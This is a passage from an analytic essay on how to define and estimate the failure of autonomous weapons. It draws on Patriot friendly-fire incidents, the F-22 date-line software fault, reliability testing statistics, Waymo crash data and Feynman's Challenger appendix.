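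It is harder to say whether anyone lost control. The crew could have held their fire until the last moment, and the board found that if they had, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had little ability to predict the system's errors. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats more than false alarms. Others did know of a weakness. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported after the war that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

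If failure means unwanted behaviour, it began when the Patriot displayed the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to correct it. But effective control was already weak before the Tornado took off. Responsibility for that weakness lies mostly with the people who set the criteria, planned the training and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. Army researchers whom Scharre quotes put more weight on the operators, who in their view had ceded responsibility for control to the machine.

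### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Scharre's account, a Patriot battery picked up a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator did not know the track was false and brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so bringing it to "ready" authorised it to fire at any active threat. The operator either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The battery fired, and the interceptor hit White's F/A-18. Army investigators could not establish why it hit the aircraft, though the interceptor's own seeker may have locked on to the F/A-18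 because it was close by.

Press reports of Central Command's findings differ from Scharre's account on two points. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told a command centre they had detected an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the targeted battery to launch status. The operator who brought the battery to ready was therefore probably obeying an order. A report in the AI Incident Database also describes the battery as mistaking the aircraft itself for a missile, whereas in Scharre's account the track did not correspond to any real object. CBS-11 News (2004) found evidence that friendly aircraft had been appearing on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, which supports Central Command's version.

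If the "missile" was White's aircraft, the accident closely resembles the Tornado's, because in both cases people were trying to destroy a real object that they had misidentified. If the track was false, the outcome was much further from what they intended, because they were trying to destroy something that did not exist and the interceptor hit an aircraft that nobody had selected as a target, even by mistake.

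The operator brought the battery to ready as a preparation to fire, but because of the mode, doing so also ordered it to fire. Firing was probably not against anyone's wishes at that moment, since the command centre believed a missile was on its way and wanted to intercept it. But the operator lost a last opportunity to check, which would have been worth having because the supposed missile was either an American aircraft or nothing at all.

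The crew that shot down the Tornado had the final say and used it badly. In the F/A-18 case, the operator lost control over the launch when the battery came to ready, because the battery no longer needed approval to fire. Nobody gave a final approval, though the operator may have expected to be asked for one. Scharre puts the underlying fault in the system's design, the training, or both.

### Acts that nobody decided on

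People hand tasks to autonomous systems partly because they cannot list beforehand every act the tasks will involve. The crew that launches a Harpy, for example, wants to destroy enemy radars in a certain area but has no intention about any one radar, because the crew doesn't know what the Harpy will find.

There are two ways to handle these gaps. On a strict reading, a system fails only when its behaviour contradicts an intention the operator actually has. On a broad reading, it fails when its behaviour falls outside what the operator would accept.

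Suppose the Harpy finds an enemy radar on the roof of a hospital. The crew did not know about the hospital and never discussed the possibility. The radar is of the right type and inside the search area, so on the strict reading the attack is not a failure. On the broad reading it is a failure if the crew would have refused to attack had anyone asked. The strict reading could reasonably count a standing intention not to bomb hospitals, which any decent crew would have. But if it has to include every such unspoken intention, it becomes hard to tell apart from the broad reading.

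One of Scharre's examples also favours the broad reading. A military sends an autonomous drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis, and the drone attacks an enemy ship when its operator does not want any fighting. The ship is a legitimate target, but attacking it might start a war. It would be odd to call the drone's behaviour correct just because the operator had formed no explicit intention about that particular ship.

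The drawback of the broad reading is that nobody can observe what an operator would have accepted. People usually ask after the event, when the outcome is known. The commander might say the attack on the hospital roof was acceptable all along if it hurt nobody and opened a safe route for a hundred aircraft, but would probably say the opposite, just as sincerely, if it killed forty patients. Asking the crew before launch about hospitals, schools and neutral ships would make their answers more trustworthy, though only for the cases somebody remembered to ask about.

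The Pentagon's limits on time and area make the gaps smaller. The 2012 directive required weapons to complete engagements within the timeframe that commanders and operators intended, and the 2023 version added the geographic area and other operational constraints. If a crew tells a loitering weapon to search a square of sea until noon, they actually intend it to attack nothing outside that square or after noon. An attack at ten past twelve is a failure on either reading. The gaps remain inside the square before noon, but the crew can study that area in advance. They can also shrink the square to make surprises rarer, though the weapon would then find fewer targets.

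The directive narrows the gaps for semi-autonomous weapons by allowing them to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 version defines such a group as a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes, such as all tanks of a certain model. Tan objects that the Pentagon has not clarified how tightly bounded a group must be. Excluding whole classes answers part of this objection, but the definition doesn't cover what happens when a group breaks up.

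### Changes after launch

Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. The tanks that the commander chose are all still there, but because they have scattered, the drones would have to determine on their own which vehicles had belonged to the formation. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice, even if the drones stayed within their search area.

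On the strict reading, the swarm could go ahead, because the commander had no intention about scattered tanks. On the broad reading, it depends on what the commander would want. The commander might be glad to avoid a delay, or might want to look again because there are farm vehicles under the same trees.

An operator's intention can change while the battlefield stays the same. A Harpy can remain in the air for more than two and a half hours, and its crew may have no way to recall it. Suppose the two sides agree a ceasefire an hour after launch, and half an hour later the Harpy destroys an enemy radar. It has done what its crew intended at launch, but they no longer want the radar destroyed.

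Scharre's definition is in the present tense, which suggests that the standard is what the operator currently intends. On that reading, a weapon could start to fail because two governments agreed a ceasefire after its launch, even though neither the machine nor its surroundings had changed, and no engineer could have prevented the failure. If the standard is instead what the operator intended at launch, a strike that breaks the ceasefire counts as correct behaviour.

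The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because the crew usually knows at launch whether it will be able to recall the weapon. If the weapon has a recall link, the crew intends from the start that it should obey later orders, and it fails if it ignores one. If it has no such link, the crew accepted at launch that it would carry on whatever happened. An attack by such a weapon during the ceasefire may be a catastrophe, and any assessment of the weapon's risk should include that danger, but the attack results from the decision to use a weapon that nobody could recall.

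### False beliefs and bad intentions

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that every piece of information pointed the same way, so he authorised his men to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No autonomous weapon was involved. Ramos had as much control over the shooting as a platoon leader could reasonably expect, but he was wrong about who was there.

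A strike during the 2026 war in Iran may raise the same problem on a much larger scale. It hit an elementary school in Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had announced an investigation.

That report gave no cause for the strike. The US military was using Anthropic's AI tools in its Iran operations, but the report did not link them to Minab, and a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

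Suppose officers chose the building from old records that wrongly showed it as part of the base. In that case, the weapon hit the building they selected. It was an unintended engagement, because they did not mean to target children, but they never lost effective control of the weapon.

If an AI system instead put the school on a list of military targets and an officer approved the list, then picking out military targets was part of the system's task, and it failed at that task in the same way as the Patriot that displayed a Tornado as a missile. An investigator has to know what task people gave a machine to decide whether it failed, and the public does not know what task the system had in the case of Minab.

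Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But machines could also catch some false beliefs. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to review. Ramos thinks a system combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan, although he opposes letting machines make the final decision. All his reports agreed with one another, so such a system would have needed another source of information, such as the positions of friendly troops, to find a contradiction.

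A commander who uses a weapon to commit a deliberate crime still has effective control of it if it does what the commander intends. Under the Pentagon's definition, collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows can make an engagement unintended, but, oddly, an attack on civilians whom the commander chose as targets is not an unintended engagement. The directive covers such attacks separately by requiring everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to comply with the law of war.

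It seems acceptable to say that a system has not failed when it does what its operator intended. A hammer used to commit murder has not malfunctioned, and calling it defective would only draw attention away from the murderer. The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes such as Ramos's. But an army that counts only its machines' failures leaves out other ways those machines might kill the wrong people.

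### A stated envelope of acceptable behaviour

Many of these difficulties would shrink if people wrote down before a mission what the system may do and then judged its behaviour against that document. Engineers often call such a set of limits an envelope. For a loitering weapon, it might list the permitted types of radar, the area and hours of the search, the distance to keep from hospitals, and the situations in which the weapon must break off or ask for instructions.

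If the commander, the operator and a lawyer all had to approve the envelope, nobody would need to argue afterwards about whose intention counted. The envelope would also fix the description of the target. ZG710 was following the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft, so an envelope that ruled out firing at anything on that path would have protected it, even with its IFF silent. Unforeseen acts would be failures if they fell outside the limits. A change of mind would have no effect until someone issued a new envelope to a weapon that could receive it. Testers could count how often a system broke its limits, which they cannot do with unexpressed wishes.

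However, an envelope is another specification, and it can also be wrong. For example, a list of permitted targets copied from outdated records could include a school. The Patriot's classification criteria and the rules of engagement worked as a kind of envelope, and the Tornado was inside it. Tighter limits would have saved the Tornado, but limits that are too tight could make the Patriot ignore a real missile, and its crew might die.

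Operators would therefore still need intent as a second standard, to judge the envelope itself. They could check the weapon against its limits and the limits against what commanders wanted, preferably before an accident. Under this arrangement, the Patriot classified the Tornado correctly by its criteria, and the people who wrote those criteria made the mistake. Any estimate of how often Patriots fail would depend on whether the Tornado incident counts as a failure.

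## What the probability of failure refers to

Scharre's probability of failure is the likelihood of unintended behaviour "in a particular environment". Estimating it requires deciding which event counts as a failure, what counts as one opportunity to fail (the unit of exposure), and which environment is meant. The Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq can give a failure rate of 18% or of less than one in a million, depending on those decisions.

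### The Patriot's record

The Defense Science Board (2005) counted three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots during the invasion. Two were the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18. In the third, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Scharre, the battery's radar had locked onto the pilot's aircraft, an F-16, and the shot destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

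Patriots fired at friendly aircraft twice. If the event is defined more broadly, as a Patriot treating a friendly aircraft as a target, the F-16 may be a third case, and there may have been others in which the crew noticed the mistake and held its fire. Those would also be failures under Scharre's definition, so two is a minimum.

A Patriot can also fail in the opposite way, by letting a real missile through. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Anyone who quotes a probability of failure for the Patriot therefore needs to say which kind of failure they mean.

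The table takes the event to be a Patriot firing at a friendly aircraft.

| Unit of exposure | Record | Rate | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement by a Patriot | 2 of 11 | 18% | Whether crews should go on trusting the machine when it recommends firing |
| One coalition sortie (a flight by one aircraft) | 2 in 41,000 | About 5 in 100,000 | Whether it is safe enough to fly where Patriots are operating |
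| One possible sighting of a friendly aircraft by a battery | 2 in millions | 1 in a million or less | How accurate the identification equipment has to be |

John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the first rate, the "unacceptable" 18%, did prompt Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, to ask for a study of the crews' performance. Vane was worried about their "absolute trust in automation". The study recommended training crews to a higher standard and giving soldiers, not the automated system, the final decision to fire.

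A pilot would care more about the rate per sortie, but that rate averages over every coalition flight, including those that never went near a Patriot. It therefore understates the danger to a pilot who flew past several batteries on the way home each day.

The third denominator is a rough estimate. If each of about 60 batteries had one chance to observe each of the 41,000 flights, there would have been 2.46 million possible sightings. The board said only that the number was "in the millions". It used this figure to explain how even a very unlikely error could cause accidents, and it called for safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to the identification equipment.

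The rate per engagement also depends heavily on how many real missiles the enemy fires. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have accounted for 0.2% of engagements instead of 18%, even though the Patriots would have been no better at recognising a Tornado. The board thought the Patriots' largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

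### Rare failures over many exposures

Let *p* be the probability of failure in one exposure. The chance of getting through that exposure safely is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the exposures are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next, the chance of getting through *n* of them safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 exposures give a 63% chance of at least one failure. The expected number of failures, *n* × *p*, is exactly one, but this is an average. There is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. With a million exposures, the expected number rises to 100 and the chance of no failures is negligible.

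Scharre uses this reasoning to argue that very unlikely failures become effectively inevitable with enough exposure. He compares them to a lottery, in which each ticket has a tiny chance of winning but somebody wins because so many people buy tickets. The argument depends on how large *n* gets. If a weapon has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each time and an army uses it a thousand times before scrapping it, the chance that it ever fails is only about one in a million.

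The formula's assumptions are also often wrong. People react to failures, so *p* changes, as it presumably did when the Army put its Patriots on standby after the Tornado shootdown. Exposures may also not be independent, especially when several machines run the same software. Suppose twelve jets on a long flight each have a 1% chance of a computer failure. If the failures are independent, there is an 11% chance that at least one jet is affected and practically no chance that all twelve are. If the jets share a flaw that would be triggered on all of them at once, there is a 1% chance that all twelve fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.12 in both cases.

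### Failure rates in different environments

A system's overall probability of failure is a weighted average. For each environment, multiply the share of use that takes place there (*w*) by the failure rate there (*p*), then add up the results:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

A hypothetical patrol drone makes 99% of its flights in clear weather, where it fails once in a million flights, and 1% in freezing fog, where it fails once in a thousand. In 100 million flights, it would fail 99 times in clear weather and 1,000 times in fog, so fog would account for about 91% of the failures. The overall rate is about 11 in a million, which greatly overstates the probability of failure in clear weather and greatly understates it in fog.

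An operator who knows about the fog problem can keep the drone on the ground in fog, which cuts the failure rate to 1 in a million without any change to the machine. For Scharre, the purpose of prediction is to let operators who know when a system will fail use it only where it will work. They also have to recognise those conditions in time. Fog is easy to see, but the Tornado's crew had no cockpit warning that their identification equipment had probably lost power.

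The weights can also change for the worse. If the drone moved to a base where a tenth of its flights were in fog, its overall rate would rise to about 100 in a million, roughly nine times its previous rate. Its good record at the old base would mislead anyone who did not know what share of those flights were in fog.

### How finely to describe an environment

"In a particular environment" could mean anything from "over Kuwait" to a full description of one minute of one flight. ZG710 was a coalition aircraft flying near a Patriot battery, and the chance of a shootdown for such aircraft was tiny. The chance must have been much higher for coalition aircraft that, like ZG710, were not answering the battery's identification signal. If the description also includes the steep descent, the broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and an isolated crew with a minute to decide, the shootdown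 looks almost certain.

All these descriptions were true of the same aircraft. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, the frequency of failure differs from class to class, and the frequencies alone do not determine which class to use.

A broad class can mix safe conditions with dangerous ones, as the drone's average did, while a narrow class may contain few past cases or none. A class containing only ZG710's last flight has a failure rate of 100%, but that rate would not have helped anyone before the flight.

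A reasonable compromise is to describe the environment using what the person making the decision knows or could find out in time. The officers who positioned the Patriot battery could have found out that it lacked the codes for the simpler identification system. They could not have known that a particular Tornado would have a power fault, though they could have asked how often such faults occur. A mechanic who discovered the fault before take-off should have used a narrower class and a much higher probability. Both the mechanic's figure and the officers' could have been right for the same flight.

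### Why software failures are not random

An engineer can estimate how a bearing's chance of breaking rises as it wears with age. Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues note in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* that software instead fails mainly because of errors in design and coding, and that the same circumstances will always produce the same failure. The probability of failure is therefore the probability that the program meets those circumstances. A "one in a million" failure rate depends on the inputs the program receives as much as on the program itself.

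The F-22's trouble at the international date line is a good example, although accounts of it differ. In February 2007 a group of them left Hawaii for Okinawa on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. About a third of the way there, according to Time, they began having problems with satellite navigation and communications. They followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. In remarks to CNN reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, retired Major General Don Shepperd said that the fuel systems had also failed and that the pilots had tried unsuccessfully to reset their systems. He thought the jets could have been in serious trouble if they had lost their tankers or met bad weather.

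Scharre cites that broadcast for his account of a total computer failure in eight jets. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), the Air Force's official report, mentions only a software issue that affected navigation. When FlightGlobal, which put the number of jets at twelve, asked whether the date line was responsible, the Air Force would not discuss it.

Time reported that the F-22 had 1.7 million lines of code, none of which handled crossing the date line. If that is right, this fault had a failure rate of zero on flights that stayed on one side of the line and close to 100% on flights that crossed it. The squadron had already deployed to Alaska, but the route from its base in Virginia does not cross the line, so that trip could not have revealed the fault. An average failure rate per flying hour would mostly have measured how often the Air Force sent F-22s across the Pacific. Lockheed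 Martin, the manufacturer, had a patch ready within 48 hours, and the jets then reached Okinawa without incident.

iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the problem to the jump in longitude from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, not to the change of date. On the way from Hawaii to Okinawa, the two happen at the same place. Further north, the date line bends west around the Aleutian Islands, so a jet there could cross the 180th meridian without crossing the date line. If iTnews is right, a commander who kept unpatched F-22s away from the date line might still have had the same failure. An operator can reliably avoid a bad environment only by knowing which feature of it causes the problem.

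The number of errors in a program does not give its probability of failure either. Scharre cites studies in which rigorous testing cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At those rates, the F-22's software would have contained between 170 and 850 errors. The probability of failure also depends on how often each error causes one, which might be never or on every flight to Japan.

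Past failures can help engineers work out what to look for. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, by Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, examines software failures at nuclear power plants and in other industries to help analysts model them in risk assessments. But the failure rate of a new program still depends on the inputs it will receive. According to the US military's system-safety standard, engineers cannot determine the probability that a single software function will fail from historical data. Engineers following the standard instead consider how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware.

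### An adversary who chooses the conditions

Fog occurs regardless of how well a drone flies in it, but an enemy who learns that the drone flies badly in fog can wait for a foggy day to attack. The enemy then chooses the weights in the weighted average. If every flight that matters takes place in fog, the drone's failure rate rises from 11 in a million to 1,000 in a million, about 91 times as high, even though the drone itself has not changed.

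With a software fault the change can be even greater. An enemy who finds the exact input that triggers the fault, and can deliver it, can make the system fail every time. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers showed they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Ordinary driving would probably never have produced that failure, however many millions of miles the cars covered. Similarly, a camera is very unlikely to encounter by chance one of the images of static that fooled Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's neural network, but an enemy could try to put one in front of it.

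A fixed failure frequency is therefore a poor guide in war, even if engineers measured it carefully. Relying on it assumes that conditions will keep occurring in the same proportions, but an enemy who learns of a weakness has a reason to change them.

This also creates a conflict within effective control. Operators need to predict their weapon's behaviour, but Scharre points out that an adversary who can predict it can exploit it. He calls this behavioural hacking, and suggests that it may have contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% in minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market using trading algorithms, though researchers dispute what caused the crash. Making a weapon less predictable might protect it from such exploitation, but would also make it harder for its own crew to control. Ideally the crew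 would know much more about the weapon's weaknesses than the enemy does, but this is difficult to guarantee once the enemy has watched the weapon fight or captured one.

### Frequency and degree of belief

So far, probability has mostly meant frequency, the share of exposures in which a failure occurs. It can also mean a degree of belief, or how confident someone should be, given their evidence, that a failure will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* considers treating the rival interpretations as analyses of different concepts. That approach suits risk assessment, where both frequencies and degrees of belief are useful.

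On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no record of real attacks from which to calculate how often such a warning was false, and instead judged it by how he expected the Americans to behave. He thought it made no sense for them to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre recounts that Petrov was right and that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

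Two people can also have different degrees of belief about the same machine. Before the invasion of Iraq, operational tests had shown that the Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley found that the crews' training did not cover these errors, and that users continued to believe the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The frequency of misclassification did not depend on what anyone believed, but anyone who had read the test results had good reason to think it was higher than the crews thought.

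Scharre's "likelihood" could mean either frequency or degree of belief. For a new weapon it has to mean degree of belief, because there is no combat record in which to count failures. It also has to mean degree of belief wherever an enemy may be looking for the trigger, because the estimate then has to include a judgement about what the enemy knows and can do. Where conditions are stable and there are many past cases, a sensible person's degree of belief should stay close to the observed frequency.

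A probability that expresses a degree of belief can look just as precise when almost no evidence supports it. An engineer might say "one in a million" after ten million realistic trials with ten failures, or after a few dozen successful trials and a conversation with the manufacturer. A commander deciding whether to use the weapon would need to know which evidence the estimate was based on.

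## What tests and operating records can show about rare failures

A few dozen successful trials cannot support a claim of one failure in a million. After 36 trials without a failure, a rate of 1 in 12 is still plausible. Testers can use the formula for repeated exposures to calculate how many failure-free trials a claim needs.

### The failure-free testing rule

Suppose an army will accept a weapon only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials, *n*, that a weapon failing at rate *p* would survive them all no more than 5% of the time:

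(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The top line is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom line is very close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence it needs about 46,000.

The 95% is how often the test would catch a bad weapon. It is not the probability that this weapon is good, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Someone who initially thought every failure rate from zero to one was equally likely would end up about 95% sure that the weapon is good. They should be less convinced if they knew that the manufacturer's last six designs had each failed about once in 5,000 engagements.

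The test can also reject good weapons. A weapon that fails once in 20,000 engagements, half the failure rate the army allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can allow for some failures, but then they need more trials.

| Failures during the test | Trials needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
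| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

Testers should choose a row of the table before they start, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad weapon several chances to pass.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. The patrol drone that makes 1% of its flights in freezing fog, and fails there once in a thousand flights, would complete 30,000 typical flights without a failure about 72% of the time. Its average failure rate is well under the limit of 1 in 10,000, so it would deserve to pass on that measure. But its failure rate in fog is ten times the limit, and 300 foggy flights are too few to reveal that reliably.

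The trials also have to be independent. Software responds to the same circumstances in the same way, so repeating one flight 30,000 times may provide little more evidence than flying it once.

The system must stay the same throughout the trials. If engineers fix a bug after 20,000 trials, those trials tested a different program. The fix probably made the program better, but it could have introduced a new error, so strictly speaking the count of trials goes back to zero.

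Finally, the estimate assumes that someone notices every failure. If testers catch only half of them, 30,000 trials with no recorded failures support a rate of 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. Failures that hurt nobody are the easiest to miss because they leave no wreckage to investigate.

### Testing for one failure in a billion

Some safety-critical equipment on airliners must have a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of running one machine continuously.

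In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

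The two NASA researchers also considered whether a "reliability growth model" could serve as a shortcut. Programs usually fail less often as testers remove bugs, and engineers can use such a model to project this improvement into the future. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that rare hardly ever causes a failure. For the other five programs in the experiment, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

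Some slow systems are easier to test. If a system receives one input a month in use and testers can feed it ten a second, they can reach the same target in 16 days. Aircraft flight controls already process ten or more inputs a second in use, so testers can't speed up their tests much.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that combining tests with other evidence, such as the use of backup systems and good design practice, supported stronger claims than any one kind of evidence. Those claims often still fell short of the reliability required by several powers of ten.

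Computers have since become much faster, which has changed how long such testing takes. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was allowed to fail at most once in every 10 million times the plant needed it. At one simulated emergency a second, one computer would take about a year to run the 30 million failure-free trials needed to show this. The requirement for a later British reactor design was one in a billion, and testing for that at the same rate would take one computer 95 years or a thousand computers 35 days.

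In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed these gains but pointed out that the main doubt is then about the simulation and the program that marks the answers. If the people who wrote the marking program misread a requirement the same way as the people who wrote the protection software, the marking program could pass a billion wrong answers.

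Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit to what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the degree of confidence wanted. They deny that it is fixed, although other writers have credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. They would prefer regulators to admit how limited their confidence is, and they disagree with engineers who conclude that, because nobody can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, regulators are right to approve equipment without a demonstration.

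They also suggest collecting evidence that a program contains no faults at all. If engineers are 99% sure of that, the chance that a fault will ever cause a failure is at most 1%, however long the program runs, so the risk does not add up over many exposures. But a faultless program is one that always meets its specification, and the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its software met its specification.

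### Driverless cars

Even failures as common as road deaths take a lot of test driving to measure. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the failure-free rule to this rate. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, and at the 2013 rate about 96 people would be expected to die over that distance.

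When Kalra and Paddock studied the testing of self-driving cars, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. They concluded that companies could not demonstrate the cars' safety through test driving alone before releasing them to the public.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

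| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The method builds on a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo takes the human figures from police reports and local mileage data, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two ordinary cars involves two human drivers, while a collision with one of its taxis usually involves only one Waymo.

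Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for them. It made no such correction to the rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. If police miss some of those crashes too, the human rates are too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

Waymo's taxis had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. For crashes with serious injuries, Waymo had three and human drivers would have had about 58, a difference much too large to be chance. But Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo's taxis are therefore safer than the people who actually drive on those streets, which is a lower standard than being safer than a sober,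 attentive driver.

Much less is known about deaths. Waymo groups them with serious injuries because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths alone. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the American average in 2013. With one death, the limit would rise to about 1.7. The national average is also a poor standard for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads.

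The record is also limited to the conditions in which the taxis have driven. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, and the company has too few freeway miles to compare. The total combines miles driven by many software versions, so the assumption that the system stays the same does not hold, and a bad update could make the next million miles more dangerous than the last. Before each release, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the new version is safe enough. The road data can only show afterwards whether the decision to release was sound. Kalra and Paddock were right about testing before release, since Waymo gathered its best evidence while carrying passengers.

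Waymo's crash rate is not quite a failure rate in Scharre's sense either. It includes crashes that other drivers caused, but leaves out every occasion when a taxi did something its operator did not intend and nobody got hurt.

### Feynman on the space shuttle

Without a long operating record, people have to rely on judgement to estimate the chance of a rare failure, and their organisation can have strong reasons to want a low estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven astronauts in January 1986, and he wrote in an appendix to its report that people at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every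 day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The flight record could not settle the matter. Challenger broke up on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. Those 24 flights could rule out only risks higher than about 1 in 8, according to the failure-free rule.

Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the shuttle's chance of success was necessarily very close to 1 because it did carry one. Having a crew aboard affected how safe the shuttle needed to be, but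 was not evidence that it met that standard.

The managers also misread their own data. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. When erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. If failure means behaviour that nobody intended, the seals had already failed several times before the launch that killed the crew in January 1986. NASA was counting lost shuttles, and it had lost none before that launch.

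The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was much closer than the managers'.

### Perrow's argument for normal accidents

Even an honest engineer can only estimate the risk of failures that somebody has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the book *Normal Accidents* that in some systems there will always be others. Scharre applies the argument to autonomous weapons. Its steps are roughly as follows:

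1. In any large system, parts break and people make mistakes from time to time.
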